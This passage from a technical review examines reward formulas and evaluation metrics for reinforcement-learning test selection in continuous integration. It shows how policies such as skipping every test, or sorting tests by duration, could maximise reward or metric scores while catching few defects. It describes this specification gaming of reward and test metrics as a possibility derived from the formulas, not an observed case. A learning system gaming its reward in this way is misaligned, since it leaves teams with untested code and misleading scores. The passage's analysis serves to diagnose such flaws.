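The rollback delay helps, but not enough to get a commit of average risk tested. At β = 10, the selector loses 3.75 points by skipping such a commit and 4.13 by running partial tests. If it can't tell risky commits from safe ones, it still earns the highest reward by skipping tests on all of them.

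Changing the unit of time matters more. With time in tens of minutes and β = 10, the formula supports a sensible policy, with no tests for the safest commits, partial tests for most of the others and the full suite for the riskiest. The tests and defects are the same as in the first column. A designer who copied the formula and the value of β from the paper, but logged time in minutes, would get a selector that leaves most commits untested.

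### The policy that Soni and colleagues report

According to the paper, the trained selector ran the full suite only on high-risk commits and chose partial tests for more than 90 percent of low-risk ones. Test time per commit fell by about 25 percent, and the selector's tests caught more than 95 percent of the defective commits.

With time in minutes, the stated reward does not favour the reported selector's behaviour. A 25 percent saving leaves 7.5 minutes of testing per commit. If 5 percent of defects escape, 0.75 percent of all commits contain an undetected defect. At β = 10, the average reward is −7.5 − 0.075, or about −7.6, whereas skipping every test earns −1.5. The selector runs many more tests than would maximise its reward, which is the opposite of specification gaming.

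There are several possible explanations:

- The program may have measured time on another scale. In tens of minutes with β = 10, the reported policy earns about −0.83, well ahead of skipping everything (−1.5) and of always running the full suite (−1), though slightly behind partial tests on every commit (−0.75).
- The fine may have been larger than the paper suggests. Soni and colleagues don't say which β produced their main results.
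- The selector may not have learned to maximize its reward. Training covered 200,000 commits, and skipping has such a large advantage that it should be easy to discover. But one passage has the share of random choices falling over 5,000 episodes, although training lasted only 2,000. (Random choices alone would average 4.3 minutes per commit, so they don't explain the 7.5 minutes either.)
- Some rule outside the reward may have forced more testing, or the paper may contain an error in the formula or the results.

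The paper's other figures don't settle the matter. Soni and colleagues put the saving at about 1,350 core-minutes over 2,000 runs, or about 0.7 core-minutes per run. Saving a quarter of a ten-minute suite would save at least 2.5 core-minutes per run.

Results for each β would help, since almost every value should produce a different policy according to the table above. Soni and colleagues announce curves of speed against missed defects for all four values, and later describe these experiments as a guide for teams choosing their own β. But the paper contains no such curves and no result for any individual β. Its charts compare the trained selector only with a pipeline that always runs the full suite. Adding a policy that never runs any tests would have taken very little work, and its score would have revealed the problem with the reward.

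The paper also defines the "defect miss rate" in two ways, as the share of defects that escape and as the share of commits that reach deployment with an undetected defect. Running partial tests on every commit would miss 30 percent of defects, but only 4.5 percent of commits would deploy with a missed defect. The conclusion's miss rate of "below 5%" could therefore describe a rather careless policy. The results section is clearer because it gives the 95 percent as a share of defective commits.

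### Rewards based on classification scores

Mhalla and Saied (2024), in *Detecting Continuous Integration Skip*, avoid having to set a fine. They use reinforcement learning to build a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about a commit that ends in "run" or "skip". In each training episode, the learner rebuilds the whole tree, and the tree then classifies a set of past commits. The reward is

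r = s(this episode) − s(last episode),

where s is a classification score. A tree that scores 0.7 after one that scored 0.5 earns 0.2, and if the next tree also scores 0.7 it earns nothing. The previous tree's score raises or lowers the reward for every possible new tree by the same amount, so the tree with the best score still earns the most.

Mhalla and Saied chose the F1 score because in most projects developers skip few commits. F1 combines precision P, the share of the tree's skips that were correct, with recall R, the share of skippable commits that it found:

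F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

In the Mockito project, developers skipped 15 percent of commits. A tree that always runs the build finds none of them, so its F1 is 0 if its undefined precision (0/0) is counted as zero, as programs usually do. A tree that always skips has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.15, so its F1 is 0.26. The trained tree's F1 was 0.79. The tree that always runs the build would have an accuracy of 85 percent. Mhalla and Saied also use AUC, a score that averages the results for skipped and unskipped commits, and both trivial trees score 0.5 on it.

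F1 therefore scores both degenerate policies low here, but that depends on which outcome it treats as positive and how common that outcome is. If developers had skipped 80 percent of the commits, always skipping would score 0.89. If the task were to find passing builds in a project where 88 percent pass, a system that always predicted a pass, and so skipped every build, would score 0.94. A high F1 should therefore be read alongside a second metric, such as the Matthews correlation coefficient, which by convention is zero for any system that always makes the same prediction. *Anticipating Future Build Results with BuildPredictor* (Macho and Stengg, 2026) reports both for its predictor of build results, with a median F1 of 0.98 and a Matthews coefficient of 0.82.

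Mhalla and Saied tested their method on 20 projects with 21,933 commits. Trained and tested within a single project, it had an average F1 of 0.81, against 0.72 for an ordinary decision tree. On one large project, SemanticMediaWiki, its AUC was only 0.58, not far above a trivial tree. They attribute this to the project needing a deeper tree than their method could handle. They also say their results show the learner's best performance, not necessarily the level at which training settled. If a training run had found a good tree and later switched to skipping every test, the published scores wouldn't show it.

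A more basic limitation is that the labels record which commits developers chose to skip, not whether the builds would have failed, so the reward doesn't account for escaped defects. A tree with a perfect score would copy the developers' decisions, including the bad ones.

In *Which Builds Are Really Safe to Skip?*, Jin and Servant tested rules that an earlier team had derived from such decisions. One rule was to skip commits that change only comments or documentation. On 82,427 builds from 100 projects, the rules skipped 22 percent of the builds in the median project and missed 19 percent of the failing ones. The skipped builds failed almost as often as builds in general. The most common reason was that the previous build had already failed, and editing a comment doesn't repair a broken build. Such a miss may do little harm if the team already knows about the failure, but the rules also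 skipped some builds that failed for new reasons.

### Build skipping with a safety threshold

Other build-skipping systems predict whether a build will fail and run it if the predicted probability is above a threshold. They learn from recorded build results rather than from a reward, but the threshold plays much the same role as β. As in apple tasting, a lower threshold implies a larger penalty for a missed failure, if the predictions are accurate.

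*A Cost-efficient Approach to Building in Continuous Integration* (Jin and Servant, 2020) introduced SmartBuildSkip, a system of this kind. It predicts results until it runs a build that fails, then runs every build until one passes and returns to predicting. This works because failures cluster. In the median project, 52 percent of failing builds came directly after another failure. During training, SmartBuildSkip gives failing builds 20 times the weight of passing ones.

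Jin and Servant's later system, PreciseBuildSkip, supplements the developers' rules with warning signs such as changes to build scripts or a failure in the previous build. A third system, Jin and Servant's *HybridCISave*, combines the predictions of six methods to decide whether to skip a build. If it runs the build, it can still leave out individual tests, but only when three methods agree. The table gives medians across projects.

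| System and setting | Saving | Failing builds run without delay |
|---|---|---|
| SmartBuildSkip, most cautious | 30% of builds | 85% |
| SmartBuildSkip, less cautious | 61% of builds | 73% |
| PreciseBuildSkip, threshold 0.047 | 5.5% of builds | 100% |
| PreciseBuildSkip, threshold 0.052 | 12.9% of builds | 96% |
| PreciseBuildSkip, threshold 0.059 | 34.8% of builds | 81% |
| HybridCISave, safest setting | 14% of build time | 100% |

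A median of 100 percent means that at least half of the projects missed no failing builds, but others may have. The SmartBuildSkip figures also come from a different set of projects. When Jin and Servant reran SmartBuildSkip at its most cautious setting on the 100 projects, it saved 18.6 percent of builds and ran 87 percent of the failing ones.

The safe settings save little and also get low F1 scores for finding failures. Jin and Servant expected this, because a cautious system runs many builds that turn out to pass, which lowers its precision. Training such a system to maximize F1 could therefore make it less safe.

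PreciseBuildSkip is also very sensitive to its threshold. At 0.047, the median project misses no failing builds, but at 0.1, the system skips nearly every build. The first threshold is equivalent to counting one missed failure as about 20 unnecessary builds, and the second to counting it as 9. Jin and Servant attribute the sudden change to the system's reliance on the result of the previous build. The system doesn't learn the result of a build it skips, so it can't use a new failure to predict the next one. An older predictor that they tested in 2020 had the same weakness, skipping most builds and running very few of the failing ones. Low priorities in RETECS sustain themselves in a similar way, although the cause there is the reward rather than an out-of-date input.

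SmartBuildSkip doesn't use the previous result in its predictions, but in a later experiment it still skipped nearly every build in some projects. Kamath, Fernandes and colleagues retested it on 20 projects in *On Combining Commit Grouping and Build Skip Prediction*, always training on earlier builds and testing on later ones. Jin and Servant had mixed earlier and later builds within a project, though they expected a test in time order to give similar results. Macho and Stengg also found that their own predictor did worse in time order. In the median project of the retest, SmartBuildSkip ran 13 percent of the builds. It ran 0.9 percent of Gradle's builds and 1.0 percent of those in the Metasploit Framework, a security testing tool.

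About 6 percent of Gradle's builds fail. SmartBuildSkip ran so few builds that, even if all of them had failed, it would have caught only about one failing build in seven. When it missed a failure, the median delay before it next ran a build was 11.5 builds across all projects and 80 in Metasploit. Kamath and colleagues suggest that the predictor had seen too few failures in such projects to recognize new ones.

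This is close to an observed case of a system that skips everything, but SmartBuildSkip has no reward to game and failed because its predictions were poor. There seems to be no published case of a selector learning to skip every test through reinforcement learning, although that policy can be derived from the formula for rewards that penalize both time and defects.

### Pricing an escaped defect

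The obvious repair is a larger fine, and one way to choose it is to estimate what an escaped defect costs. Jin and Servant describe a method by Herzig and colleagues, which Microsoft has used, that compares two amounts for each test:

cost of running = machine time + P(false alarm) × cost of inspecting it

cost of skipping = P(defect found) × hourly cost per engineer × hours of delay × number of engineers

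Herzig and colleagues put machine time at $0.03 a minute, an inspection at $9.60, and an escaped defect at $4.20 per engineer for each hour of delay. They set the probability of a false alarm at 4 percent and of finding a defect at 7 percent.

If a team of ten engineers takes 24 hours to fix a defect, an escaped defect costs 4.20 × 24 × 10 = $1,008. Running a ten-minute test costs $0.30 for the machine and about $0.38 for possible false alarms, or $0.68 in total. Skipping it costs 7 percent of $1,008, or about $71, so the team should run the test.

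With the same price applied to the reward of Soni and colleagues, β should be 33,600 instead of 10, because $1,008 pays for 33,600 minutes of machine time at $0.03 a minute. The full suite then beats partial tests for any commit with a risk above 0.07 percent, so a selector with this reward would run the full suite on practically every commit. That policy is also degenerate, but it is probably the right one for a suite that costs 30 cents to run.

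The answer depends on whose time the reward includes. If a developer waits for the results and that developer's time costs $60 an hour, the same defect is worth about 1,000 minutes. Partial tests are then worth running when the defect risk is above about 0.4 percent, and the full suite when it is above 2.3 percent, so a selector still has something to learn.

These figures all rest on estimates that may not apply at other companies. In 2020, Jin and Servant declined to use Herzig and colleagues' dollar amounts because the amounts came from Microsoft, but they later used them in HybridCISave to reproduce the method. Converting β into minutes or dollars is still a useful check, because few designers would knowingly let a defect through to save ten minutes of testing.

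### Setting a limit on missed defects

A penalty for escaped defects doesn't tell the team how many will escape. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this argument about deep learning in general. They recommend stating a non-negotiable requirement as a limit rather than as a penalty with a fixed weight. The weight sets a trade-off, so designers have to train a model, measure the result, change the weight and train again. In one of their examples, getting a neural network to use about half of its possible connections took seven training runs. A designer can also relax the requirement by lowering the weight, which may look like routine tuning.

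For some limits, no fixed weight works. Suppose a team wants no more than 5 percent of defects to escape, and its selector can't tell commits apart, so that each has a 15 percent risk. With the test times and catch rates from Soni and colleagues' simulator, the best policy is to skip everything until β reaches 28.6, to run partial tests on everything until it reaches 155.6, and to run the full suite on everything above that. The share of defects that escape goes from 100 percent to 30 percent to zero. The team could get 5 percent by running partial tests on one commit in six and the full suite on the rest, for an average of 8.8 minutes per commit. But no fine makes this mix better than every other policy. (At exactly 155.6 it ties with the two policies it combines.)

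Ramirez and colleagues illustrate the alternative with the Lagrangian approach, which adjusts the weight during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (share of defects that escaped − 0.05)).

Here λ takes the place of β, and η sets how quickly it changes. Training starts with λ at zero, and the selector learns to skip everything. All defects escape, so λ rises. When λ reaches 28.6, the selector switches to partial tests, but 30 percent of defects still escape and λ keeps rising. Above 155.6, the selector runs the full suite, nothing escapes, and λ starts to fall. λ then moves back and forth around 155.6. It rises five times as fast as it falls, because 30 percent is 25 points above the 5 percent limit and zero is 5 points below it. The selector therefore spends about one sixth of the time on partial tests, which is the mix the team wanted. The team would have to deploy that mix, since the policy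 from the last step alone would miss either 30 percent of the defects or none.

Applying such limits to policies is known as constrained reinforcement learning. Soni and colleagues cite a 2017 paper, *Constrained Policy Optimization*, next to their reward formula, but the formula uses a fixed penalty. Their reported results would make sense under a limit. If the selector never skips testing entirely, it must run partial tests on about 36 percent of commits to average 7.5 minutes, and those commits must contain about a sixth of the defects to produce a 5 percent miss rate. A selector that can recognize safer commits could plausibly achieve this, but that doesn't show that they used a limit.

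The team also has to limit the right quantity. In Metasploit, one of the projects that Kamath and colleagues studied, 3.4 percent of builds fail. A rule that allows undetected failures in up to 5 percent of commits would therefore let a selector skip every build. A limit on the share of failures that go undetected would prevent this, because a selector that skips every build misses every failure.

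Either limit requires a count of missed failures, which live CI doesn't provide, as Spieker and colleagues point out. The counts may also be too small to be a useful guide. A simulated run of 100 commits contains about 15 defects, so a 5 percent limit allows less than one missed defect per run. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a model can stay within a limit on its training data and still exceed it on new data.

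Kamath and colleagues propose a Timeout Rule that forces a build at regular intervals, whatever the predictor's output, and groups several commits into one build. It needs no count of missed failures. It cut the delay in finding failures to one or two commits, with 26 percent fewer builds than grouping alone. The rule prevents a selector from skipping everything, but it doesn't correct a reward that favours doing so. With β = 3 and time in minutes, a selector under such a rule would still earn the most by skipping every commit between the forced builds. The team would then be testing on a fixed schedule, which it could set up without a learned selector.

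## What the evaluation metrics count as success

Researchers on test prioritization often use the metrics APFD, cost-weighted APFD, NAPFD or NRPA. These are short formulas that one can check by hand. On test histories with few failures, some of them can give a nearly perfect score to a selector that skips every test and so finds no failures.

### APFD and its cost-weighted form

APFD, the average percentage of faults detected, goes back to a 1999 paper by Rothermel and colleagues. For n tests and m faults,

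APFD = 1 − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m) / (n × m) + 1 / (2n),

where r₁ is the rank of the first test that reveals fault 1, r₂ the rank of the first that reveals fault 2, and so on.

APFD is equivalent to an average score across faults. In a suite of ten tests, a fault scores 0.95 if the first test reveals it, 0.85 if the second does, and so on down to 0.05 for the last. With two faults, APFD is 0.90 if the tests at ranks 1 and 2 reveal one each, and 0.10 if the tests at ranks 9 and 10 do. A random order averages 0.5.

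The best possible APFD depends on how many tests fail. In a suite of ten tests, it is 0.95 if one fails and 0.75 if five fail. If all ten fail, every order scores 0.5. An APFD of 0.75 can therefore be perfect on one project and mediocre on another.

Most test histories don't record which fault made a test fail, so Spieker and colleagues count failing tests in their metric, as they do in their rewards. Bagherzadeh, Kahani and Briand (2021) do the same in *Reinforcement Learning for Test Case Prioritization*, a different study from Lousada and Ribeiro's paper of the same title. This changes the score. Suppose one fault breaks the first four of ten tests and another breaks only the last. Counting faults gives 0.50, because the selector found one fault immediately and the other last. Counting failing tests gives 0.65, because the first fault counts four times.

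APFD also treats a one-second test and a one-hour test as equally long. Elbaum, Malishevsky and Rothermel (2001) addressed this in *Incorporating Varying Test Costs and Fault Severities into Test Case Prioritization*, with a metric that weights tests by cost and faults by severity. Prado Lima and Vergilio (2023), in *An Evaluation of Ranking-to-Learn Approaches for TCPCI*, use it with equal severities:

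APFDc = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_m) / (m × total cost of all tests).

Here s₁ is the total cost of the tests from the one that reveals fault 1 to the end of the run, minus half the cost of that test. If cost means time, each fault's score is the fraction of the run that remains when the test that reveals it is half finished.

If a suite has a ten-minute test and a one-minute test, and only one of them fails, APFD is 0.75 when the failing test runs first and 0.25 when it runs second, regardless of which test fails. APFDc also depends on how long each test takes. If the short test fails, APFDc is 0.95 when it runs first and 0.05 when it runs after the ten-minute test. If the long test fails, the scores are 0.55 and 0.45, because running the short test first delays the result by only a minute.

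### How NAPFD treats missed failures

Both of these metrics assume that every test runs. NAPFD, which Prado Lima and Vergilio credit to Qu, Cohen and Woolf (2007) in *Combinatorial Interaction Regression Testing*, also covers schedules that leave tests out:

NAPFD = p − (sum of the ranks of the failing tests that ran) / (m × n) + p / (2n).

As before, p is the share of failing tests that the schedule found. Prado Lima and Vergilio define m as the number of faults that the whole suite would detect. NAPFD is then the average score across all failures, where each failure found scores the same as in APFD and each one missed scores zero. NAPFD can't be negative, and finding one more failure always raises it.

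The formula printed in Spieker and colleagues' RETECS paper divides by the number of failures the schedule *found*. This makes no difference if the schedule finds every failure, but it can change the score considerably if the schedule misses some. Suppose five tests in a suite would fail, and a schedule runs ten tests and finds one failure, at rank 1. The printed formula gives 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11. If the test at rank 10 also fails, the schedule has found two of the five failures, but its score drops to 0.4 − 0.55 + 0.02 = −0.13. Under the other definition, which divides by all five failures, the score rises from 0.19 to 0.20.

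In the earlier example with four tests, the schedule that finds the login failure and misses the payment failure scores 0.125 by the printed formula and 0.375 by the other. The printed formula may be only a misprint, which would leave the published charts unaffected. The program calculates its scores in scenarios.py, according to the README in kael-pan's copy of *Reinforced Test Case Selection (RETECS)*. Anyone comparing NAPFD figures from two studies needs to know which denominator each program used.

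NAPFD also depends on n, which Spieker and colleagues define as the number of tests in the schedule, not in the suite. If the only failing test runs first and nothing follows it, NAPFD is 0.5. If nine passing tests follow it, NAPFD is 0.95, although the developer learns about the failure at the same moment. Under a time limit, a selector could raise its score by filling the remaining time with short tests that always pass. Using the size of the whole suite for n would remove this advantage.

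### Cycles in which nothing fails

When no test fails in a cycle, APFD and NAPFD are undefined because both divide zero by zero. Bagherzadeh and colleagues found that some earlier studies scored such cycles as 1. Many projects have few cycles with failures, so the scores of 1 dominate the average even though they were given where the selector had no failures to find.

Bagherzadeh and colleagues used several projects, including Compress, an Apache library for handling compressed files. Only 7 of its 438 cycles contain a failure. Under the convention that a cycle without failures scores 1, a random order of all tests averages (431 × 1 + 7 × 0.5) / 438, or about 0.99. An order that put the failing tests last every time would still average 0.98. In log replay, a selector that ran no tests would also average 0.98, scoring 1 in the 431 cycles without failures and 0 in the other seven.

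The table shows the same calculation for some of the systems in Prado Lima and Vergilio's study, using their counts of cycles and failures. The calculation assumes that a cycle without failures scores 1 and a missed failure scores 0.

| System | Cycles | Cycles with failures | Average for running nothing | Average for a random order of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google log | 259,388 | 2,924 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
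| ZXing | 605 | 11 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Retrofit | 2,711 | 125 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Paint Control | 20,711 | 1,980 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| OkHttp | 6,215 | 1,408 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| IOF/ROL | 2,392 | 1,627 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| LexisNexis | 54 | 54 | 0 | 0.50 |

An average of 0.95 would be worthless on the Google log but excellent on LexisNexis. Even for a single test history, the score depends on how the researcher divides it into cycles. For example, Paint Control is one of the two ABB Robotics logs that Spieker and colleagues published. Bagherzadeh and colleagues use essentially the same verdicts in 332 larger cycles, 252 of which contain a failure. This lowers the average score for running no tests from 0.90 to 0.24.

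The convention would be even worse in live CI. A selector that runs no tests finds no failures, so every cycle counts as free of failures and scores 1. If two of ten tests fail, a selector that runs all ten with the failing ones first scores 0.90. As a live reward, the metric would therefore give a higher score to running no tests than to running them all in the best order. This follows from the formula, but no one has reported it in a trained selector.

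Coleman, a tool whose documentation repeats two of the RETECS rewards, has a function that sets default values for NAPFD and APFDc. According to its *Evaluation* page, the program calls this function when there are "no detected failures in the test suite", but the page doesn't give the default values. If they were 1, and "detected" meant detected by the schedule, a schedule that ran no tests would get a perfect score even in log replay.

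Bagherzadeh and colleagues report no APFD for cycles without failures. This removes unearned credit in log replay, but it would not be enough in a live evaluation. If a selector missed every failure in a difficult cycle, that cycle would drop out of its average, and its score would come only from cycles in which it found a failure.

### NRPA and the reference order

For cycles without failures, Bagherzadeh and colleagues use the normalized rank percentile average (NRPA), which compares a selector's whole order with a reference order. They took the metric from *Learning-to-Rank vs Ranking-to-Learn* (Bertolino, Guerriero and colleagues, 2020), which compared ten learning algorithms on Apache Commons projects. Bagherzadeh and colleagues' reference order puts all failing tests before all passing ones and, within each group, shorter tests before longer ones.

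The printed formula is a double sum, but it simplifies. In a cycle with k tests, give each test k points for first place, k − 1 for second, and so on down to 1 for last. Let a be a test's points in the selector's order and b its points in the reference order. Then

NRPA = (sum of a × b over all tests) / (sum of b × b over all tests).

Three tests in exactly the reverse of the reference order score (1×3 + 2×2 + 3×1) / (9 + 4 + 1) = 10/14, or 0.71, which is high for the worst possible order. For k tests, the worst order scores (k + 2) / (2k + 1), which is always above one half. A random order averages 3(k + 1) / (2(2k + 1)), which is 0.81 for six tests and approaches 0.75 for large suites.

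Bagherzadeh and colleagues describe the scale as running from 0 to 1, and treat a score of 0 as difficult to reach, when the formula makes it impossible. They do warn that random orders score highly, and they leave out every cycle with fewer than six tests for that reason. (A cycle with one test always scores 1, and they found published averages that included such cycles.)

Their second, more serious warning is that NRPA gives a failing test no special weight beyond its place in the reference order. Suppose a cycle has ten tests and only the slowest fails. One selector sorts the tests from fastest to slowest, so the failing test runs last. Its NRPA is 0.88, well above the random average of 0.79, but its APFD is only 0.05. Another selector runs the failing test first and then the others from slowest to fastest. Its APFD is 0.95, but its NRPA is only 0.69. Nearly any developer would prefer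 the second order. The NRPA penalty for running the failing test last shrinks in longer cycles. With 24 tests, about the average for Compress, the first selector's NRPA is 0.94.

Bagherzadeh and colleagues found that, in cycles 1 to 10, 13 and 40 of Paint Control, a trained selector got a low APFD because it ranked the failing tests badly, but a high NRPA because it ordered the passing tests well by duration. They report similar contradictions in all their data sets and conclude that NRPA is a poor metric when there are failures, especially if only a few tests fail per cycle.

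### Three ways to learn an order

In one of the largest experiments on reinforcement learning for test prioritization, Bagherzadeh and colleagues combined ten standard learning algorithms with three ways of turning the task into a series of decisions. This left 21 combinations, because some algorithms don't work with every kind of decision and they dropped one pairing that took more than 12 hours to train on a single cycle. They trained each on the recorded results of one cycle, tested it on the next, trained it on that one, and so on through the log.

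They ran each experiment once, with default settings, and argue that training and testing 308,448 selectors makes up for the lack of repetition. But the eight data sets contain 1,836 cycles in total, so the 21 combinations give only 38,556 selectors. Their figure is eight times larger because it multiplies by the number of data sets again, although the 1,836 cycles already cover all eight.

Two of the data sets, Paint Control and IOF/ROL, are logs from ABB Robotics that record only each test's age, average duration and past verdicts. The other six come from Apache Commons projects written in Java. For these, the selector also receives measurements such as the length and complexity of the code that each test exercises.

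In the *pointwise* version, the selector sees one test at a time and gives it a score between 0 and 1, and the program sorts the tests by score. The reward is

r = 1 − (reference place − score)²,

with the reference place rescaled to run from 0 for the first test to 1 for the last. A selector that gives every test a score of 0.5 earns about 92 percent of the maximum, although its scores contain no information about the order. The formula doesn't favour this policy over a good one, but little reward separates the two. Even with perfect estimates of risk, the formula is not very sensitive to failures. If the slowest test has a 30 percent chance of failing, its expected reference place is about 0.7, and that is also the best score to give it. It then runs after most of the suite.

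In the *listwise* version, the selector sees all the tests at once and repeatedly picks the next one to run. In the paper's text, the reward depends on the distance between the place the selector gives a test and the test's reference place. The printed algorithm instead compares the reference place with the test's position in the input list, which the selector can't change. A test then earns the same reward whether the selector picks it first or last, so every complete order earns the same total.

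The listwise selectors had NRPA scores between 0.76 and 0.80 on the Apache projects, about what random orders would score. Bagherzadeh and colleagues attribute these scores to the large input, which would need far more training data. They may be right, but if their program follows the printed algorithm, the reward gave the selectors almost nothing to learn from, and more data wouldn't have helped.

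Picking a test a second time earns a reward of 0 and doesn't end the episode, so the only penalty is delay. Some listwise selectors took more than 200 seconds on average to order the tests for a cycle. Bagherzadeh and colleagues suspect this was because the selectors kept choosing tests they had already picked.

In the *pairwise* version, the selector sees two tests and decides which should go first. A standard sorting method, merge sort, builds the full order from these decisions. The rewards are:

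- 1 for putting a failing test before a passing one
- 0.5 for putting the shorter test first when both fail or both pass
- 0 for any other choice

This version gave the best results, and its reward is also the easiest to analyse.

### What sorting by duration earns

If duration is unrelated to failure, a selector that ignores failures and always puts the shorter test first earns an average reward of 0.5 per pair, however many tests fail. When both tests have the same verdict, it earns the full 0.5. When one fails and the other passes, it is right half the time and earns 0.5 on average.

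The maximum is only slightly higher if failures are rare. With a failure rate of f, a random pair has different verdicts with probability 2f(1 − f), and a perfect selector earns 1 on those pairs and 0.5 on the rest. The selector that sorts by duration earns

1 / (1 + 2f(1 − f))

of that maximum.

The paper gives a failure rate of 0.06 percent for Compress, but elsewhere it gives the range for the Apache projects as "0 to 0.06" without a percent sign, which could also mean 6 percent. The number of failed cycles shows that 0.06 percent is the right reading. Six percent of Compress's 10,335 test runs would be about 620 failures, or nearly 90 in each of its seven failed cycles, but an average cycle has only 24 tests. One failure per failed cycle would give 0.07 percent, close to the printed figure. The other projects' figures are also consistent with this reading, except for Math, where the printed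 rate of 0.01 percent amounts to less than one failure but the paper also lists seven failed cycles.

At 0.06 percent, sorting by duration earns 99.9 percent of the maximum reward. At Paint Control's rate of 19.36 percent it earns 76 percent, and at IOF/ROL's 28.66 percent it earns 71 percent. (Merge sort doesn't compare random pairs, so the exact shares in training would differ.)

A selector that always puts failing tests first but otherwise orders tests at random earns only 50 percent of the maximum on Compress. On Paint Control it earns 74 percent, still slightly less than the selector that ignores failures. Perfect information about failures earns more than perfect information about durations only when more than about 21 percent of tests fail.

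The reference order uses both failures and durations and earns the most reward, so the reward doesn't force a choice between them. But a real selector doesn't know which tests will fail, so it has to act on probabilities. Suppose a slow test fails with probability q and a fast one never fails. Putting the slow test first earns q on average, and putting the fast one first earns 0.5 × (1 − q), so the slow test should go first only if q is above one third. In Compress, where about one run in 1,500 fails, few tests are likely to reach that level. A selector that maximized its expected reward would then sort almost entirely by duration.

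Durations are also much easier to learn. The paper defines a test's execution time as the average duration of its earlier runs, and the selector receives this average as an input. The selector only has to compare two of its inputs to sort by duration.

### Results on eight test histories

The table shows the pairwise version with the ACER algorithm, which Bagherzadeh and colleagues chose as the best overall. The earlier method is RETECS for the ABB logs and MART for the Apache projects. MART learns many small decision trees from a fixed set of past results, without reinforcement learning. The averages for a random order are calculated from the formulas and each project's average number of tests per cycle.

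| Data set | Cycles with failures | Metric | Random order | Pairwise ACER | Earlier method | Reference order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codec | 0 of 178 | NRPA | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Compress | 7 of 438 | NRPA | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Imaging | 2 of 147 | NRPA | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1 |
| IO | 3 of 176 | NRPA | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Lang | 2 of 301 | NRPA | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1 |
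| Math | 7 of 55 | NRPA | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Paint Control | 252 of 332 | APFD | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| IOF/ROL | 203 of 209 | APFD | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

Bagherzadeh and colleagues conclude that pairwise ACER comes very close to the optimal order when it has information about the code, and that it is accurate enough to use in practice. ACER also beat the reinforcement learning selectors of Bertolino and colleagues, which scored between 0.84 and 0.90 on the same projects.

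On Codec, the scores measure only how closely the selector sorts tests by duration, because none of the 178 cycles contains a failure and the reference order is therefore shortest test first. A score of 0.98 means that the selector learned to put short tests first, but slightly less well than a one-line sorting command, which would score 1. On Compress, the same command would score 1 in 431 cycles and at least 0.5 in the other seven, for an average above 0.99, which also beats the trained selector. Bagherzadeh and colleagues tried a simple rule on the ABB logs, but not on the Apache projects.

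On the ABB logs, where most cycles contain failures and the metric is APFD, the results are much weaker. The best score of any combination was 0.73 on Paint Control and 0.57 on IOF/ROL. These selectors closed 59 percent of the gap between a random order and the best possible one on Paint Control, and 24 percent on IOF/ROL. RETECS, with its small network, closed 62 and 45 percent, though the difference between ACER and RETECS on Paint Control was not statistically significant. Putting recently failed tests first, without any learning, scored 0.77 and 0.63, matching or beating every trained selector.

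According to Bagherzadeh and colleagues, the ABB logs contain too little information, because a test's history alone doesn't predict failures well enough. The Apache data includes more about the code, but it also contains almost no failures and was scored with a different metric. Any of these differences could explain the higher scores, and the last two could do so even if the information about the code were useless.

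It would help to know where the selectors ranked the failing tests in the 21 failed cycles of the Apache projects, but the results include no APFD for those cycles. Bagherzadeh and colleagues noticed contradictions between APFD and NRPA in all their data sets, which suggests that at least some of the failing tests ranked low.

Whether this counts as specification gaming depends on the data. In the Paint Control cycles with a low APFD and a high NRPA, the selector was making mistakes that reduced its reward, and it would have earned more by moving the failing tests forward. On the Apache projects, a selector could ignore failures completely and lose about a thousandth of its reward. A high score there fits the definition of gaming better, but nobody has reported where the failing tests were ranked, so the evidence for gaming so far comes from the reward formula rather than observed behaviour.

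### The case for rewarding speed

Bagherzadeh and colleagues chose 0.5, half the reward for finding failures, because they regard finding failures as more important than saving time. But they also wanted the selector to learn from pairs of passing tests, which make up nearly all the pairs in the Apache projects because failures are so rare. They suggest that a team confident that failures are very rare could even give duration priority over the verdict in the reference order.

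Running short tests first has some merit, as it did under the AINTMA reward, because a test might fail. If every test passes, the order saves no time, because the full run takes equally long either way. Low failure rates are normal. Bagherzadeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,108 Java projects in which the median project had a failed test in only 2.9 percent of its builds. The bonus for running shorter tests first should therefore depend on how likely a failure is.

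For example, a ten-minute test might have a 10 percent chance of failing and a one-minute test a 0.1 percent chance. Running the short test first delays news of a failure by 0.1 minutes on average (10 percent of one minute). Running the long one first delays it by 0.01 minutes (0.1 percent of ten minutes), so the long test should go first. The pairwise reward is about 0.10 for running the long test first and 0.45 for running the short test first.

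A smaller bonus would correct many such choices. If the bonus were 0.01 instead of 0.5, a slow test with more than a 1 percent chance of failing would rank ahead of a fast test that never fails. But sorting by duration would still earn about 95 percent of the maximum on Compress, because few pairs there include a failing test.

The selector would need more failures to learn from. Researchers who study prioritization without machine learning often plant artificial faults in the code, but Bagherzadeh and colleagues reject this for learned selectors because random faults are unrelated to a project's history. Training more often on the real failures would raise their share of the reward, but Compress has only about seven, and a selector could memorize them.

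## Experiments that compare rewards on recorded test histories

A reward formula shows what a selector is rewarded for. To find out what selectors actually learn, researchers can train the same learner with different rewards on a recorded test history and score each version on the known verdicts. Telling poor learning from gaming requires both the score and the reward each version earned. Few studies report both, so readers often have to infer the earned reward from the formula.

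### RETECS on three test histories

Spieker and colleagues trained the table and network versions of RETECS with each of their three rewards. They limited every schedule to half the time the full suite takes and averaged the results over 30 repetitions. The table below describes their three logs and the bank data that Lousada and Ribeiro used later. The last column gives the average number of verdicts per cycle divided by the number of tests in the log.

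| Log | Tests | Cycles | Verdicts | Failures | Tests with a verdict in an average cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint Control | 114 | 312 | 25,594 | 19.4% | 72% |
| IOF/ROL | 2,086 | 320 | 30,319 | 28.4% | 5% |
| Google | 5,555 | 336 | 1,260,617 | 0.25% | 68% |
| Bank | 1,379 | 303 | 417,837 | 63.9% | 100% |

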